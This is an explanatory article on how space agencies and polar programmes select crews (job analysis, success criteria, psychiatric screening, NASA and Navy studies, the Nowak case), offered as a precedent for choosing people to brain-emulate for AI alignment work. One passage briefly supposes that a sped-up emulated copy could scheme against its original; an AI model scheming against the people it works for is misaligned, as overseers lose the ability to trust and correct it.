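# Astronaut and polar crew selection as a precedent for choosing minds to emulate

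## What crew selection is and why it is compared with choosing minds to emulate

Crew selection is how space agencies and polar research programmes choose people to live and work for months in places that are hard to reach and leave. It combines medical and psychiatric examinations, psychological tests, interviews and group observation, nearly all of which happen before departure. The leader of an Antarctic station in midwinter has to manage with the people already there, whereas an employer in a city can dismiss a bad hire or call in a specialist.

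Brain emulation, which is still hypothetical, would run a detailed computer model of a particular person's brain. Some writers have proposed scanning a chosen person, starting one or more copies and setting them to work on hard problems, perhaps cut off from the outside and thinking far faster than normal. Like those who select crews, whoever picked that person would have to choose in advance, with little chance of supervising the copies closely or helping them in time. Agencies have decades of practice choosing crews under these constraints, so their methods and mistakes are worth examining.

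### A winter on the ice and six months in orbit

Psychologists use the term isolated and confined environment for a setting where a small group cannot leave and has little outside contact. Concordia, a station that France and Italy run on the high plateau of East Antarctica, roughly 1,000 kilometres from the coast, is about as clear an example as exists. The last aircraft of the summer leaves around the beginning of February, and a crew of a dozen or slightly more stays until aircraft return in November. Nobody arrives or leaves during this winter-over, which lasts about nine months. Temperatures fall below minus 70 degrees Celsius, and the sun stays below the horizon for about three months. The crew can write and talk to their families over a satellite link, but a doctor on the station has to treat any illness with the equipment at hand. Pilots have on rare occasions collected a patient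 from the American station at the South Pole in midwinter, but Concordia's crews plan on being unable to evacuate.

The International Space Station is in one respect less remote, though it looks more so, because its crew could be back on the ground within about a day in an emergency. A spacecraft with a seat for each of them always stays docked. Usually seven people live aboard, most for about six months, and crews overlap, so newcomers join experienced colleagues. The crew talks to mission control through most of the day and can make video calls home.

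Some emergencies leave no time even for that. *How the 'right stuff' to be an astronaut has changed* (Bennett, 2020) describes a spacewalk in 2013 during which water leaked into the helmet of the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano. It covered his eyes and nose, then his microphone, so he could not speak to Houston or his partner outside, and nobody could have coached him back to the airlock. He felt his way there in about seven minutes, blind and breathing through his mouth.

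Longer voyages would take away most of the station's advantages. *Human behavior and performance in deep space exploration* (Pagnini, Manzey and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by experts whom the European Space Agency invited, lists what changes on the way to Mars: longer missions, smaller quarters, delayed communication, more decisions for the crew to make alone and no prospect of quick rescue. Researchers can study some of these conditions in analogue missions, which simulate space missions on Earth, and in real stations such as Concordia. But the paper adds that agencies designed their current selection and training for low Earth orbit, and that researchers have studied extreme independence and the constant threat of being beyond rescue only to a very limited degree. By inference, an isolated emulation would resemble a Mars crew more than a space station crew, and the agencies themselves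 have the least evidence about Mars crews.

### The vocabulary of selection

Selecting out means rejecting candidates who have, or are at high risk of, a disqualifying psychiatric condition, as when an agency turns down a gifted engineer because she has had two episodes of psychosis. Selecting in means choosing, among healthy candidates, those with the qualities the job needs. For example, if two equally skilled and healthy doctors apply for one winter post, a panel selects in by taking the one who stayed patient through a rainy week of sharing tents.

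A criterion is the measure of success that selectors try to predict, such as the rating a station leader gives each member at the end of the winter. The choice of criterion strongly affects what counts as success, in ways that are easy to miss. A programme that counted only psychiatric emergencies would record a winter without any as a complete success, even if half the crew had stopped speaking to the other half.

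Crew autonomy is the extent to which a crew plans and decides without direction from mission control. Aboard the space station, an astronaut with a failing pump can ask Houston what to do. Near Mars, a question could take more than twenty minutes to reach Earth and the answer just as long to come back, so the crew would decide for themselves whether to shut the pump down, then report afterwards.

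### What an emulation would be

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the original system's outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may capture the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer would either recall the event or report that it could not.

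To make an emulation, researchers would record how living brains behave, then preserve the chosen brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and image them. They would trace every nerve cell and its connections through the images, add rules for how the cells respond and change, and connect the resulting model to a simulated body. Existing methods of mapping a brain at this resolution destroy it, so the person who supplies the scan (the "template", a term also used for the saved scan) could not be interviewed again afterward.

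Since the saved scan is data, an operator could start any number of copies from it. The copies would begin with the same memories and temperament, then diverge as their experiences differed. The operator could also start one copy under test conditions to see how it behaves before relying on others, whereas a space agency cannot duplicate a candidate for testing.

The speed-up is the number of subjective hours an emulation lives through in one hour of ordinary time. At a speed-up of 100, one calendar week would hold almost two subjective years, and a supervisor who went out for an hour would be away for about four days of the emulation's time. The speed-up alone would therefore make the crew autonomous, even with a perfect communication link to the outside.

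### Why some people want emulated researchers

The interest in emulation comes largely from work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Thirty researchers met near Oxford in May 2023 to ask whether emulation could arrive soon enough to help. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes the hope that software that starts from a human brain might share human values without anyone having to work out how to install them. In the organisers' view, the strategy made sense only if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) did not arrive too soon, concerted effort could bring emulation forward by a lot, and hurrying did not create new dangers. In the version relevant to selection, a project would copy a few trusted researchers and run the copies fast during the critical years,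 so that safety work kept pace with AI.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* treats a sped-up copy of a person as proof that a more capable mind can share the aims of a less capable one. It allows that the copy could plausibly scheme against the original, for example if the original made it work without pause. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also expects an emulation's motives to stay close to those of the original brain. It adds that those motives might not survive in such a strange environment, and that many humans are already untrustworthy, selfish or cruel. If safety depends on the copy having a particular person's motives, it matters a great deal who is selected and how that person changes under isolation.

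Others reject an earlier step in the plan, developing emulations at all. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that producing a whole emulation requires first producing partial ones, which would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, says in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he took up the subject mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but is now less sure that emulation would reduce them, given how fast AI is moving.

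### How far brain emulation has come by late 2026

No emulation of a human exists. Zanichelli and colleagues found no model of any animal that scored well on all the properties they looked for. The smallest animal the field studies, the worm *C. elegans*, has about 300 nerve cells, and biologists published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. Models now reproduce some of the worm's movements, but Davy Deng, a doctoral student who contributed to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, points out that scientists still have not managed to emulate its brain activity. He concludes that a wiring diagram alone holds too little information.

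In 2024 researchers completed the connectome, a map of neural connections, of an adult female fruit fly's brain. It contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, explains how Philip Shiu and colleagues turned that map into a model. Each neuron became a simple unit that accumulates current, fires at a threshold and resets. The modellers used the map to determine which neurons connect and through how many synapses. For everything else they used predictions from another model or one value for the entire brain. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Experimenters tested this model's predictions by activating the same cells in living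 flies, and found that some were right and others wrong.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and released a video of a virtual insect that walks, grooms itself and eats. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), claims much less. Every 15 milliseconds the program feeds sensory events into Shiu's model, reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body, and passes instructions such as turning or grooming to controllers already trained to move like a fly. Learning, hormones and states such as hunger are largely absent. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a few lines of rules (groom if dusty, feed at sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Shiu, who is Eon's head of engineering and co-wrote the 2025 report, conceded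 in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that the result is not a full copy of a fly.

*The digital sphinx* (2026), a University of Washington paper with Bingni Brunton as first author and Tuthill as a coauthor, describes an experiment that connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body, using an artificial network trained to translate between them. The hybrid walked like a real fly. Reviewers for eLife rated the evidence for the basic claim as solid but asked for fuller analysis. This suggests that if an emulation chatted and joked like its template during a short trial run, that would be only weak evidence that it had the same mind.

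Brain mapping keeps advancing. On 3 September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. The map was made by the Janelia Research Campus, Google and partners. Press counts of its neurons range from roughly 150,000 in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* to more than 166,000 in *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, which cites Google Research. The largest dense reconstruction in the mouse that Zanichelli and colleagues list is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years for a complete mouse map, while Schons thinks one could be made in about five years for $100 million. Eon nevertheless plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years,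 according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, which is hard to reconcile with either estimate.

The largest human sample at this resolution is also about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain. By the time of the 2025 report, researchers had fully checked 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 cells. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away, and Schons gives a similar range.

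Even a finished emulation might not run very fast. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, estimates a maximum of about five times normal speed with current connections between chips, at a cost of some $40,000 an hour. The computer must update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time and synchronise all its processors before the next update. At ten times normal speed, each update could take only 10 microseconds, but the neuron calculations alone would take about 11 on a cluster of 20,000 high-end chips. These figures are rough, many of the memo's estimates were made with an AI model's help, and better hardware could overturn them. If they held, an emulation would still need about five weeks of ordinary time to live through a six-month stay.

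The memo's other warning is more relevant to selection. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for how its connections change could be effectively drunk or insane, since drugs, sleep loss and small genetic differences all alter how a brain learns and regulates emotion. A selection panel would have examined the original person, but the copy doing the work might differ in ways nobody had measured.

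Writers have compared emulation candidates with astronauts only in passing, most directly in an online exchange about "uploadonauts". Nobody has tested whether any crew-selection method would pick a good mind to emulate, and nobody can without emulations to observe. Each step from crew records to choosing a mind is therefore an inference, and is labelled as one below.

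## Defining what the job demands

Before an agency can decide who suits a post, it has to work out what the person in it will do. Psychologists call this step job analysis. People familiar with the work describe its tasks and hazards and name the qualities each one needs. They rate how much each quality matters and how much harm its absence would do. Some also judge whether a newcomer must already have the quality or could learn it later. A selection panel can use the ratings to weight each quality.

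A list of a job's demands depends partly on who writes it. The US Navy asked the psychiatrists and psychologists who screened its Antarctic volunteers to describe the stresses of a small station (Gunderson, 1966, *Adaptation to Extreme Environments*). They named isolation, the constant presence of the same people, the need to hold in anger, monotony, physical hardship and loss of status. Men who had spent the winter there also worried about fire, keeping clean when all water came from melted snow, and keeping in touch with their families. Only about a third of them thought crowding was a problem. The clinicians were right about most of the sources of stress, but Gunderson thought they had probably overestimated how stressful the winter was.

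### The Navy's Antarctic stations

*Selection for Antarctic Service* (Gunderson, 1966) describes the jobs at the American Antarctic stations, which the Navy ran in the 1960s. The cook worked in the mess hall, which was also the social centre, so he had company nearly all the time. The radioman often worked alone, in winter for 24 hours at a stretch, listening through radio blackouts with little result. The hospital corpsman rarely needed his medical training, spent most of his time on odd jobs, and felt less useful as the year went on. All of them hauled ice for the snow melter and took turns at kitchen and cleaning duty, which was hard on anyone who cared a lot about rank.

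These stations had roughly 8 to 30 people, while McMurdo had about 250 and was much like an ordinary naval base. The Navy found that men with many hobbies and activities did better than average at McMurdo but worse at the small stations, which had little room for either.

Gunderson wanted a measure of success that would fit a cook as well as an electrician. At each of seven small stations, he had the two leaders separately rank their men in the order they would choose them for another Antarctic expedition. The men also said which of their companions they would serve with again. The leaders' rankings and the men's choices correlated at 0.63, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. He averaged the two into a single score.

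To find out what lay behind that score, he had the leaders rate each man on 21 traits. He kept eleven, added the men's own nominations of friends, and used factor analysis, a technique that groups items which rise and fall together. Three pairs emerged:

- **Emotional stability:** emotional control and acceptance of authority, as rated by the leaders.
- **Task motivation:** industriousness and the drive to achieve, also as rated by the leaders.
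- **Social compatibility:** likability as rated by the leaders, and friendship nominations from the other men.

Together the three traits correlated at 0.89 with the overall score, or 0.75 when Gunderson left out social compatibility. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the leaders who ranked the men had also rated their traits. They show what leaders and companions meant by a good man to winter with, but not that anyone could have identified such a man beforehand.

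Later writers changed the labels. *Psychology at the end of the world* (Roberts, 2011) reports that an analysis of more than 1,000 people who had wintered pointed to three critical factors, which the psychologist Peter Suedfeld described in 1991 as ability, stability and compatibility. "Ability" is broader than what Gunderson measured. Most of his volunteers were already competent at their trades, so he had leaders judge how hard each man worked.

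Gunderson scored leadership separately from the three components. Effective and ineffective station leaders were about equally self-confident and ambitious, but the effective ones had more control over their emotions, were more flexible and took more interest in their men's problems. No single formula suited every trade, so the Navy's researchers eventually calculated separate prediction equations for construction workers, for administrative and technical staff and for civilian scientists, according to *A Review of Psychological Studies in the U. S. Antarctic Programme* (1988).

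### NASA's lists for short and long missions

NASA faced a similar question in the 1990s, when its astronauts began moving from shuttle flights of a week or two to stays of months. For *Critical Astronaut Proficiencies Required for Long-Duration Space Flight* (1999), Galarza and Holland asked experts which non-technical skills each kind of mission needed. A draft NASA report by Hysong, Galarza and Holland, *A Review of Training Methods and Instructional Techniques*, gives the fullest account of the method. Twenty astronauts, cosmonauts and support staff from the United States, Russia and Europe rated 47 skills. They also rated the importance and likelihood of 42 demands of the job, such as noise, separation from family and the visibility of every mistake. Five other experts sorted the skills into ten groups, and a factor analysis produced similar groups.

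| Group of skills | Rank, long missions | Rank, short missions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental and emotional stability | 1 | 2 |
| Performance under stress | 2 | 1 |
| Group living | 3 | 7 |
| Teamwork | 4 | 4 |
| Coping with family separation | 5 | 6 |
| Motivation | 6 | 8 |
| Judgement and decision-making | 7 | 3 |
| Conscientiousness | 8 | 5 |
| Communication | 9 | 9 |
| Leadership | 10 | 10 |

The biggest rise, of four places, was in group living, which covers getting along with people one cannot get away from. Judgement fell four places, despite the longer and riskier stay. The experts were thinking mainly of a space station, where mission control is always available to help with decisions, so their ranking may be a poor guide to a mission without that help. A skill can also fall in rank without becoming less important, if other skills become more important.

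NASA's next analysis, *Identifying the "Right Stuff"* by Barrett, Holland and Vessey, compared four types of mission: current ones, those of the near future and two possible kinds of deep-space exploration. The team began with a panel of veteran astronauts, then interviewed 26 people for about an hour and a half each: 21 who had lived on the space station, two who had flown on the shuttle and three specialists in behavioural health. The interviews produced 18 competencies, which are qualities described through the behaviour that shows them. The team then asked 28 experts, 15 of whom replied, to rate each competency from 0 to 100 for every mission type, to rank all 18, and to say whether an astronaut must have each one when hired or could learn it on the job.

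The experts gave every competency a fairly high score, and the scores tended to rise from current missions to exploration. The largest jump, about ten points, came where the mission descriptions introduced both a smaller vehicle and delayed communication, so the ratings cannot show which change worried the experts more. The experts rated much the same competencies as most important for all four mission types.

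Fifteen replies are very few, and none came from anyone who had done the deep-space job, because nobody has. Astronauts who had lived with a constant link to Houston were estimating what they would need without one. Anyone defining an emulation's job would face a worse version of this problem.

The results nevertheless changed how NASA chose people. *Behavioral Components of NASA's 2017 Astronaut Selection* (Beven, Holland and colleagues, 2018) shows that NASA assessed applicants for the classes of 2009 and 2013 against ten qualities almost identical to the 1999 groups. For the class of 2017, it used six qualities from a 2014 analysis done with station veterans: self-regulation, resilience, teamwork, small group living, operational problem solving, and leadership-followership. The last term covers both taking charge and working well under someone else. NASA keeps the subdivisions of these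 six qualities secret so that applicants cannot rehearse for them.

### The space station partners' model

Crews on the International Space Station come from several agencies, which needed a shared description of good conduct. A working group on training produced one, which Schmidt (2008) sets out in *International Space Station Human Behavior and Performance Competency Model*. It lists the behaviour that the partner agencies recommend requiring of anyone on a long international mission. It omits technical skill, and it omits memory, concentration and other mental abilities on the assumption that agencies test those during selection. A second volume by Schmidt adds examples for each behavioural marker, an action that an instructor can see and assess.

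Baldwin's *Integrating Space Flight Resource Management Skills into Technical Lessons* lists the eight skills for flight controllers: communication, cross-cultural skill, teamwork, decision-making, team care, leadership and followership, conflict management, and situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening around you and what is likely to happen next. NASA kept the crew's skills for controllers but changed some definitions.

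The partners wrote the model for training, but have since used behavioural markers to set requirements for selection. *Behavioral Markers to Assess During Selection for Active and Non-Active Astronauts* (Baxley and Picano, 2024) describes how the American, European, Canadian and Japanese agencies each rated every behaviour as required, desired or not required at selection, then discussed their ratings until they agreed. They separated active crew, who dock spacecraft, walk in space or operate robotic arms, from people who might only do research aboard. Everyone needs to manage stress and live and work in a small group, even on missions of a few days. Situation awareness, decision-making and conflict management matter more on missions longer than two weeks. How much leadership matters depends on whether the person is active crew.

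### From one task to a set of observable signs

The pump that fails near Mars in the earlier example might cool the cabin. Repairing a failed system while messages are delayed is too broad a task to select for, so an analyst would break it into parts. For each part, the analyst would name a quality and a sign of it that an observer could record during a simulation. The signs below are illustrative. Several follow the "stop, think, act, review" routine that Baldwin describes, which NASA borrowed from a nuclear power plant.

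| Part of the task | Quality it needs | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds | Self-regulation | Says what has failed and checks for immediate danger before touching anything |
| The cause is unclear | Situation awareness | Names two possible causes and the reading that would tell them apart |
| Earth cannot answer in time | Decision-making | States the temperature at which the crew must act without waiting, and a fallback if the repair fails |
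| Two people work for hours in a cramped bay | Teamwork and group living | Hands over when tired, and is still civil in the sixth hour |
| The commander prefers another repair | Followership and conflict management | Objects clearly, gives a reason, then carries out the decision if it is safe |
| Earth needs a report | Communication | Puts the actions, readings and remaining doubts in one message |
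| The pump restarts | Conscientiousness | Keeps checking the readings, and reopens the problem if they drift |

The analyst would next ask how much harm each missing quality could do. That depends on the equipment as well as the person. If the cabin stays cool for a day without the pump, a hesitant engineer can wait for Earth and lose little. If it overheats in fifteen minutes, the same hesitation could kill the crew. *Human and space ethology as a methodology-based solution for interdisciplinary research* (Tafforin and Tognini, 2025) describes the balance agencies want as taking initiative while respecting hierarchy and procedures. Here the two could conflict, and a panel would need to know beforehand which it preferred. It would also have to decide what to leave to training. An engineer can learn the pump's wiring after being hired, but it is less clear that anyone can teach a short-tempered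 one to stay civil in the sixth hour.

### The criterion problem

A list of qualities is only expert opinion until someone checks whether people who have them do the job better. The check requires a criterion, meaning an independent measure of success, which is unusually hard to get for crews.

Gunderson rejected serious failure, such as a breakdown that leaves someone unable to work, as a measure of performance because it was too rare to separate one man from another. If, say, one winterer in fifty failed outright, researchers would need about 1,000 winterers, or fifty station-winters at twenty people a station, to collect even twenty failures. He could not easily count finished work either, because the men did different jobs, events beyond their control disrupted their plans, and no outsider could watch them. He therefore had to rely on the opinions of the people who were there.

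Such opinions can depend on how much the rater likes the man. In the second year of a follow-up study at eight stations, leaders' ratings of emotional stability correlated at 0.78 with their ratings of likability, but at only 0.48 with crewmates' ratings of emotional stability. It seems that leaders tended to think the men they liked were also stable. Gunderson acknowledged that the raters' concepts overlapped considerably and that leaders' own values influenced their judgements. He also converted ranks within each station to a common scale, so the best man at a miserable station scored about as well as the best man at a happy one, and the scores would not show if a whole crew did badly.

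Being liked is part of the job in a place nobody can leave. The American astronaut Mike Barratt, in Discover's *Do You Have What It Takes to Be an Astronaut*, describes his office as full of people who are "comfortable to be with". But a crew member who keeps pointing out that a repair is unsafe may be right even if he is uncomfortable company, and a popularity rating would count against him. The choice of criterion also changes who looks suitable. Among Navy men at small stations, those with longer service tended to be rated higher for leadership, while those in higher pay grades tended to be rated lower for likability.

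There are also few astronauts to study. According to Beven and colleagues, NASA chose 359 candidates in the 59 years to 2017, about six a year, and had 44 active astronauts in 2018. Researchers cannot simply pool them, because they flew in different vehicles for anything from days to months, and NASA changed the qualities it wanted over time.

With so little flight data, NASA's psychologists checked new tests by seeing whether the scores matched experts' and interviewers' ratings of the critical skills (Galarza and Holland, 1999, *Selecting Astronauts for Long-Duration Space Missions*). This can show that a test and an interviewer agree about a candidate. But if the experts were wrong about what a long mission needs, a test could pass this check and still favour the wrong people.

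## Psychiatric screening and why agencies added select-in criteria

NASA set psychological requirements for astronauts in 1958, but its experts didn't rank the skills needed for group living until about forty years later. For much of that time, psychological selection meant screening for mental illness, according to *Forty Years of Psychological and Psychiatric Selection of NASA Astronauts* (Holland, 2000). The system changed as the agency prepared to send crews to a space station for months at a time.

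### From thirty hours to two

In early 1959 NASA's Space Task Group reviewed the records of 508 experienced pilots to find its first astronauts, for Project Mercury. According to the journalist Stefanie Waldek, it wanted men under 40 in top physical health who had graduated from test pilot school. Years of military flying had probably already weeded out many unstable people from among these pilots, but the psychiatric examination still took about 30 hours. Examiners looked for signs of mental disorder and also studied how the men performed under stress.

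Santy, Faulk and Holland (1991) report in *Psychiatric diagnoses in a group of astronaut applicants* that by 1987 the examination had shrunk to a two-hour interview in which each examiner decided what to ask. They add that the evaluations of these years applied both select-in and select-out criteria. That seems to conflict with Holland's later account, but examiners may well have looked for good qualities without an agreed way to measure them.

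The shorter examination may have seemed reasonable because Shuttle flights lasted a week or two and NASA knew of no behavioural emergency on any American space flight. NASA still said there had been none around 2017, according to Scientific American's *Mental Health in Outer Space*. Losing a common procedure probably mattered more than spending fewer hours on each applicant. If one psychiatrist asked about past depression and another did not, NASA could not tell whether two applicants differed or only their interviews did.

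### The structured interviews

Patricia Santy, a psychiatrist at NASA's Johnson Space Center from 1984 to 1991, helped develop new psychiatric standards for applicants, according to MSNBC. She and her colleagues also designed a semi-structured interview, in which every examiner covers the same disorders but can follow up on the answers. They took the disorders from the third edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-III), the American handbook that lists the symptoms required for each diagnosis.

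Examiners gave the interview to 117 applicants during one astronaut selection, and nine (7.7 per cent) met the criteria for a diagnosis. The count includes illnesses such as depression and personality disorders, but also the manual's "V codes", which describe problems such as marital trouble that are not mental disorders, so the nine were not necessarily all seriously ill.

Faulk, Santy and colleagues (1992), in *Results of the psychiatric, select-out evaluation of US astronaut applications*, examined 106 applicants who had passed the initial screening. The examiner now asked freely about the applicant's life, then worked through one standard set of questions about past and present illness and another about personality. Nine applicants (8.5 per cent) met the criteria for a diagnosis, but only two of the disorders were disqualifying.

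The researchers knew that people who badly want to fly have a reason to hide symptoms, so they also looked at "near" diagnoses, where an applicant met at least half the criteria for a disorder. If applicants had denied everything, the interviewers would have found hardly any of these. The check is reassuring about outright denial, but someone who admits to three mild symptoms may still hide a fourth that would complete the diagnosis.

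Santy and her colleagues thought selection needed more than better psychiatric screening. In an extract that Dalitsch (2016) reprints in *This Month in Aerospace Medicine History*, they argue that longer missions would make it more important for both select-out and select-in procedures to be reliable, valid and fair.

### How many people a screening test gets wrong

A screening test's sensitivity is the share of people with a disorder whom it identifies, and its specificity is the share of people without one whom it clears. To measure either among astronaut applicants, researchers would need an independent way of knowing who had a disorder, so the values here are only illustrative.

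Suppose that 1,000 people apply and that 7.7 per cent of them, or 77, have a disorder. A test with a sensitivity of 80 per cent identifies about 62 of the 77 and misses 15. If its specificity is 90 per cent, it clears 831 of the 923 healthy applicants and wrongly rejects 92. The agency therefore turns away 154 people, most of whom are healthy.

| Share with a disorder | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | Healthy people rejected | Share of those rejected who have a disorder |
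|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | 80% | 90% | 15 | 92 | 40% |
| 7.7% | 95% | 70% | 4 | 277 | 21% |
| 2% | 80% | 90% | 4 | 98 | 14% |

In the second row, stricter examiners miss only four cases but reject three times as many healthy people. The third row is for a rarer disorder, which may be more realistic for conditions serious enough to disqualify someone. Only about one rejection in seven is correct in that row, even though the test is no worse than in the first.

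NASA can wrongly reject many applicants and still fill its astronaut classes. For its 2009 class it received 3,535 applications, according to *NASA Astronaut Selection 2009*, and hired nine people. An Antarctic station, by contrast, may need a particular kind of electrician by October. Gunderson notes that the Navy's small stations typically had only one specialist in most trades, so rejecting a healthy applicant could make a post hard to fill.

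The missed cases matter more than their small number suggests. In the first row, 15 of the 846 people the test clears (1.8 per cent) have a disorder. If an agency drew crews of twelve at random from those 846, about one crew in five would include at least one person with a disorder.

The 7.7 per cent figure also has a weakness as a starting point. It is the share of applicants whom examiners diagnosed with a psychiatric disorder, using the kind of interview whose accuracy is in question. Any applicants who hid their symptoms would have lowered the figure, and any mistaken diagnoses would have raised it.

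### What the Navy's screening achieved in Antarctica

Far more people have gone through long isolation in polar programmes than in space programmes. By 1966, more than 1,500 people in the American programme had spent a winter in Antarctica, several times the number of astronauts NASA has ever chosen.

The Americans began serious testing around the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a research effort in which twelve nations worked in Antarctica. Roberts traces this to a man's mental breakdown at one station and the collapse of crew relations under a poor leader at another. A psychiatric examination might have prevented the breakdown, but it would have done little about the crew's relations unless the leader was ill.

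Under the system that followed, volunteers first had to meet the technical requirements of their trade. Navy screening centres then gave them medical and psychiatric examinations. Each applicant also filled in a booklet about his childhood, schooling, religion, sports, past symptoms and work.

*Navy Psychiatric Assessment Program in the Antarctic* reports that nobody had a documented psychotic illness in the programme's first five years. Six men went on the sick list for psychiatric reasons, but only one of them, a man diagnosed with a personality disorder, had been through the assessment. The paper concludes that the programme had apparently kept out people who would become seriously ill.

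That is encouraging but hard to interpret. If hundreds of men skipped the assessment, it would not be remarkable that five of the six had done so. And since the Navy did not send the men it rejected, nobody knows how many of them would have coped with the winter.

Over the same five years, the psychiatrists came to see a man's effectiveness at his job as the most important factor in adjusting to the isolation, followed by the make-up of the group. They no longer considered any neurotic trait except extreme rigidity disqualifying in itself, but they still considered personality disorders a serious problem. By the early 1960s, the Navy had thus begun to move from selecting out towards selecting in, long before NASA formalised the two phases.

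Some people who passed psychiatric screening still developed disorders. Roberts puts the rate of psychiatric disorder at Antarctic stations at about 5 per cent, citing *Incidence of psychiatric disorders after extended residence in Antarctica* (Palinkas, Glogower and colleagues, 2004) among other sources. Mood and sleep disorders were the most common. The rate depends on what researchers count, and another published figure, which includes everyone who met the DSM-IV criteria for any disorder, is 12.5 per cent.

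Five per cent is high for people whom doctors had already examined and cleared. In the first row of the table, the corresponding figure was 1.8 per cent. For screening errors alone to produce 5 per cent, with the same specificity and the same share of applicants with a disorder, the examiners would have had to miss more than half of all cases. It is more likely that some winterers were healthy when they arrived and became ill later. *Mental Health Problems in Antarctica* supports this with evidence from three expeditions, in which complaints of insomnia, anxiety, depression and hostility rose significantly during the winter.

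Cases serious enough for evacuation are rarer. *Markers of Distress Among Antarctic Evacuees* reports that of the 88 people in a nine-month study at the American station McMurdo, four had emergency evacuations, two of them for psychiatric reasons.

The British Antarctic Survey used no psychiatric screening, at least up to 2011. Roberts writes that it preferred an application form and a personal interview. If its winterers fell ill no more often than the Americans, that would count against the value of the American examinations. A fair comparison would need to account for differences between the stations and in how each programme recorded illness.

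### Why an examination misses people

People who want to work in space or at the poles have good reason to appear healthy, both before and after they are hired. Terence McGuire, formerly NASA's chief spaceflight psychiatrist, thought the agency's screening was sound, but he explained in *Astronaut Screening Process Sound, Former NASA Psychiatrist Says* that pilots tend to avoid doctors because a flight surgeon (a physician who looks after flying crews) is one of the few people who can ground them. In an interview that Shostack quotes in *Astronaut Screening & Privacy*, Santy said that astronauts with medical or psychiatric problems secretly sought help outside NASA's system.

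The committee that reviewed NASA's health care in 2007 found that nobody it interviewed knew of any astronaut who had ever sought behavioural health care for himself or herself, which fits her account. In a corps of about a hundred people with dangerous jobs and long absences from home, some probably needed care and either got it elsewhere or went without, though it is possible that none needed it.

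Even an honest applicant can become ill later. The psychiatrist Nick Kanas, who once took part in astronaut selection, told Psychiatric News in *Recruiting Mentally Healthy Astronauts* (2009) that some astronauts had experienced alcoholism, depression or marital problems after returning from space. He compared this with physical health, which no entry examination can guarantee either.

However accurate psychiatric examinations become, they will still miss people who are hard to live with but have no disorder. A station doctor might have no psychiatric history, sleep well and answer every question truthfully, but also correct people constantly and be unable to bear sharing a kitchen. A psychiatrist would rightly clear her, though her eleven colleagues might regret her selection by June.

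### Two phases with different rules

NASA separated psychiatric screening from the assessment of suitability. *Screening for Psychopathology Versus Selecting for Suitability*, by Holland, Galarza and colleagues, describes a select-out phase, in which failing the psychiatric standards immediately disqualifies an applicant, and a select-in phase, in which assessors rate the remaining applicants on ten factors for both short and long missions. KBR's *HHPC Teams Join Forces to Execute the Selection Process* (2025) shows that NASA still used both psychiatric interviews and suitability exercises in its 2025 selection.

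The phases also differ legally. American disability law generally lets an employer require a medical examination only after making a job offer that depends on the result. The employer may then reject someone for a disability only if the reason relates to the job. The Rehabilitation Act applies these standards to federal agencies. A test designed to reveal a mental disorder counts as a medical examination, even if the employer calls it a personality test.

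A suitability test, such as a questionnaire about how someone likes to work in a team, is not medical, so an employer can use it earlier in hiring. But it also raises the legal question of whether it unfairly excludes some groups. If far fewer women than men pass, for example, the employer may have to show that the test measures something the job requires. An agency that uses one interview for both medical screening and suitability testing could therefore have trouble justifying a rejection, because it would be unclear which rules applied.

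Holland and colleagues also list data storage and staff training among the differences. A psychiatric diagnosis belongs in a confidential medical file, but a selection board has to see suitability ratings to use them. By 2007, NASA reported the two results separately, according to Johnson Space Center's *NASA JSC Internal Assessment of Medical Practices after Nowak Incident* (2007). The psychiatrist gave a yes or no, and the selection board received an assessment of each applicant's suitability for short or long flights.

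### Lisa Nowak and the 2007 reviews

Lisa Nowak, a Navy officer whom NASA selected in 1996, flew on the shuttle *Discovery* in July 2006 and by all accounts did her job well. On 5 February 2007, police in Orlando, Florida, arrested her after a confrontation with an Air Force officer, Colleen Shipman, in an airport car park. The police report listed attempted kidnapping, attempted vehicle burglary with battery, destruction of evidence and battery (NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Astronaut Corps*, 2010). Nowak later pleaded guilty to burglary and battery.

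NASA had examined her thoroughly when she applied, but had not planned to do so again. In the Los Angeles Times article *NASA mental exam a one-time deal* (2007), a spokeswoman confirmed that shuttle astronauts had no further psychological assessment unless someone raised a concern. For space station crews, however, the Johnson review lists psychiatric assessments six months and one month before launch, a private 15-minute conference every two weeks in orbit, and further assessments 3, 14 and 30 days after landing.

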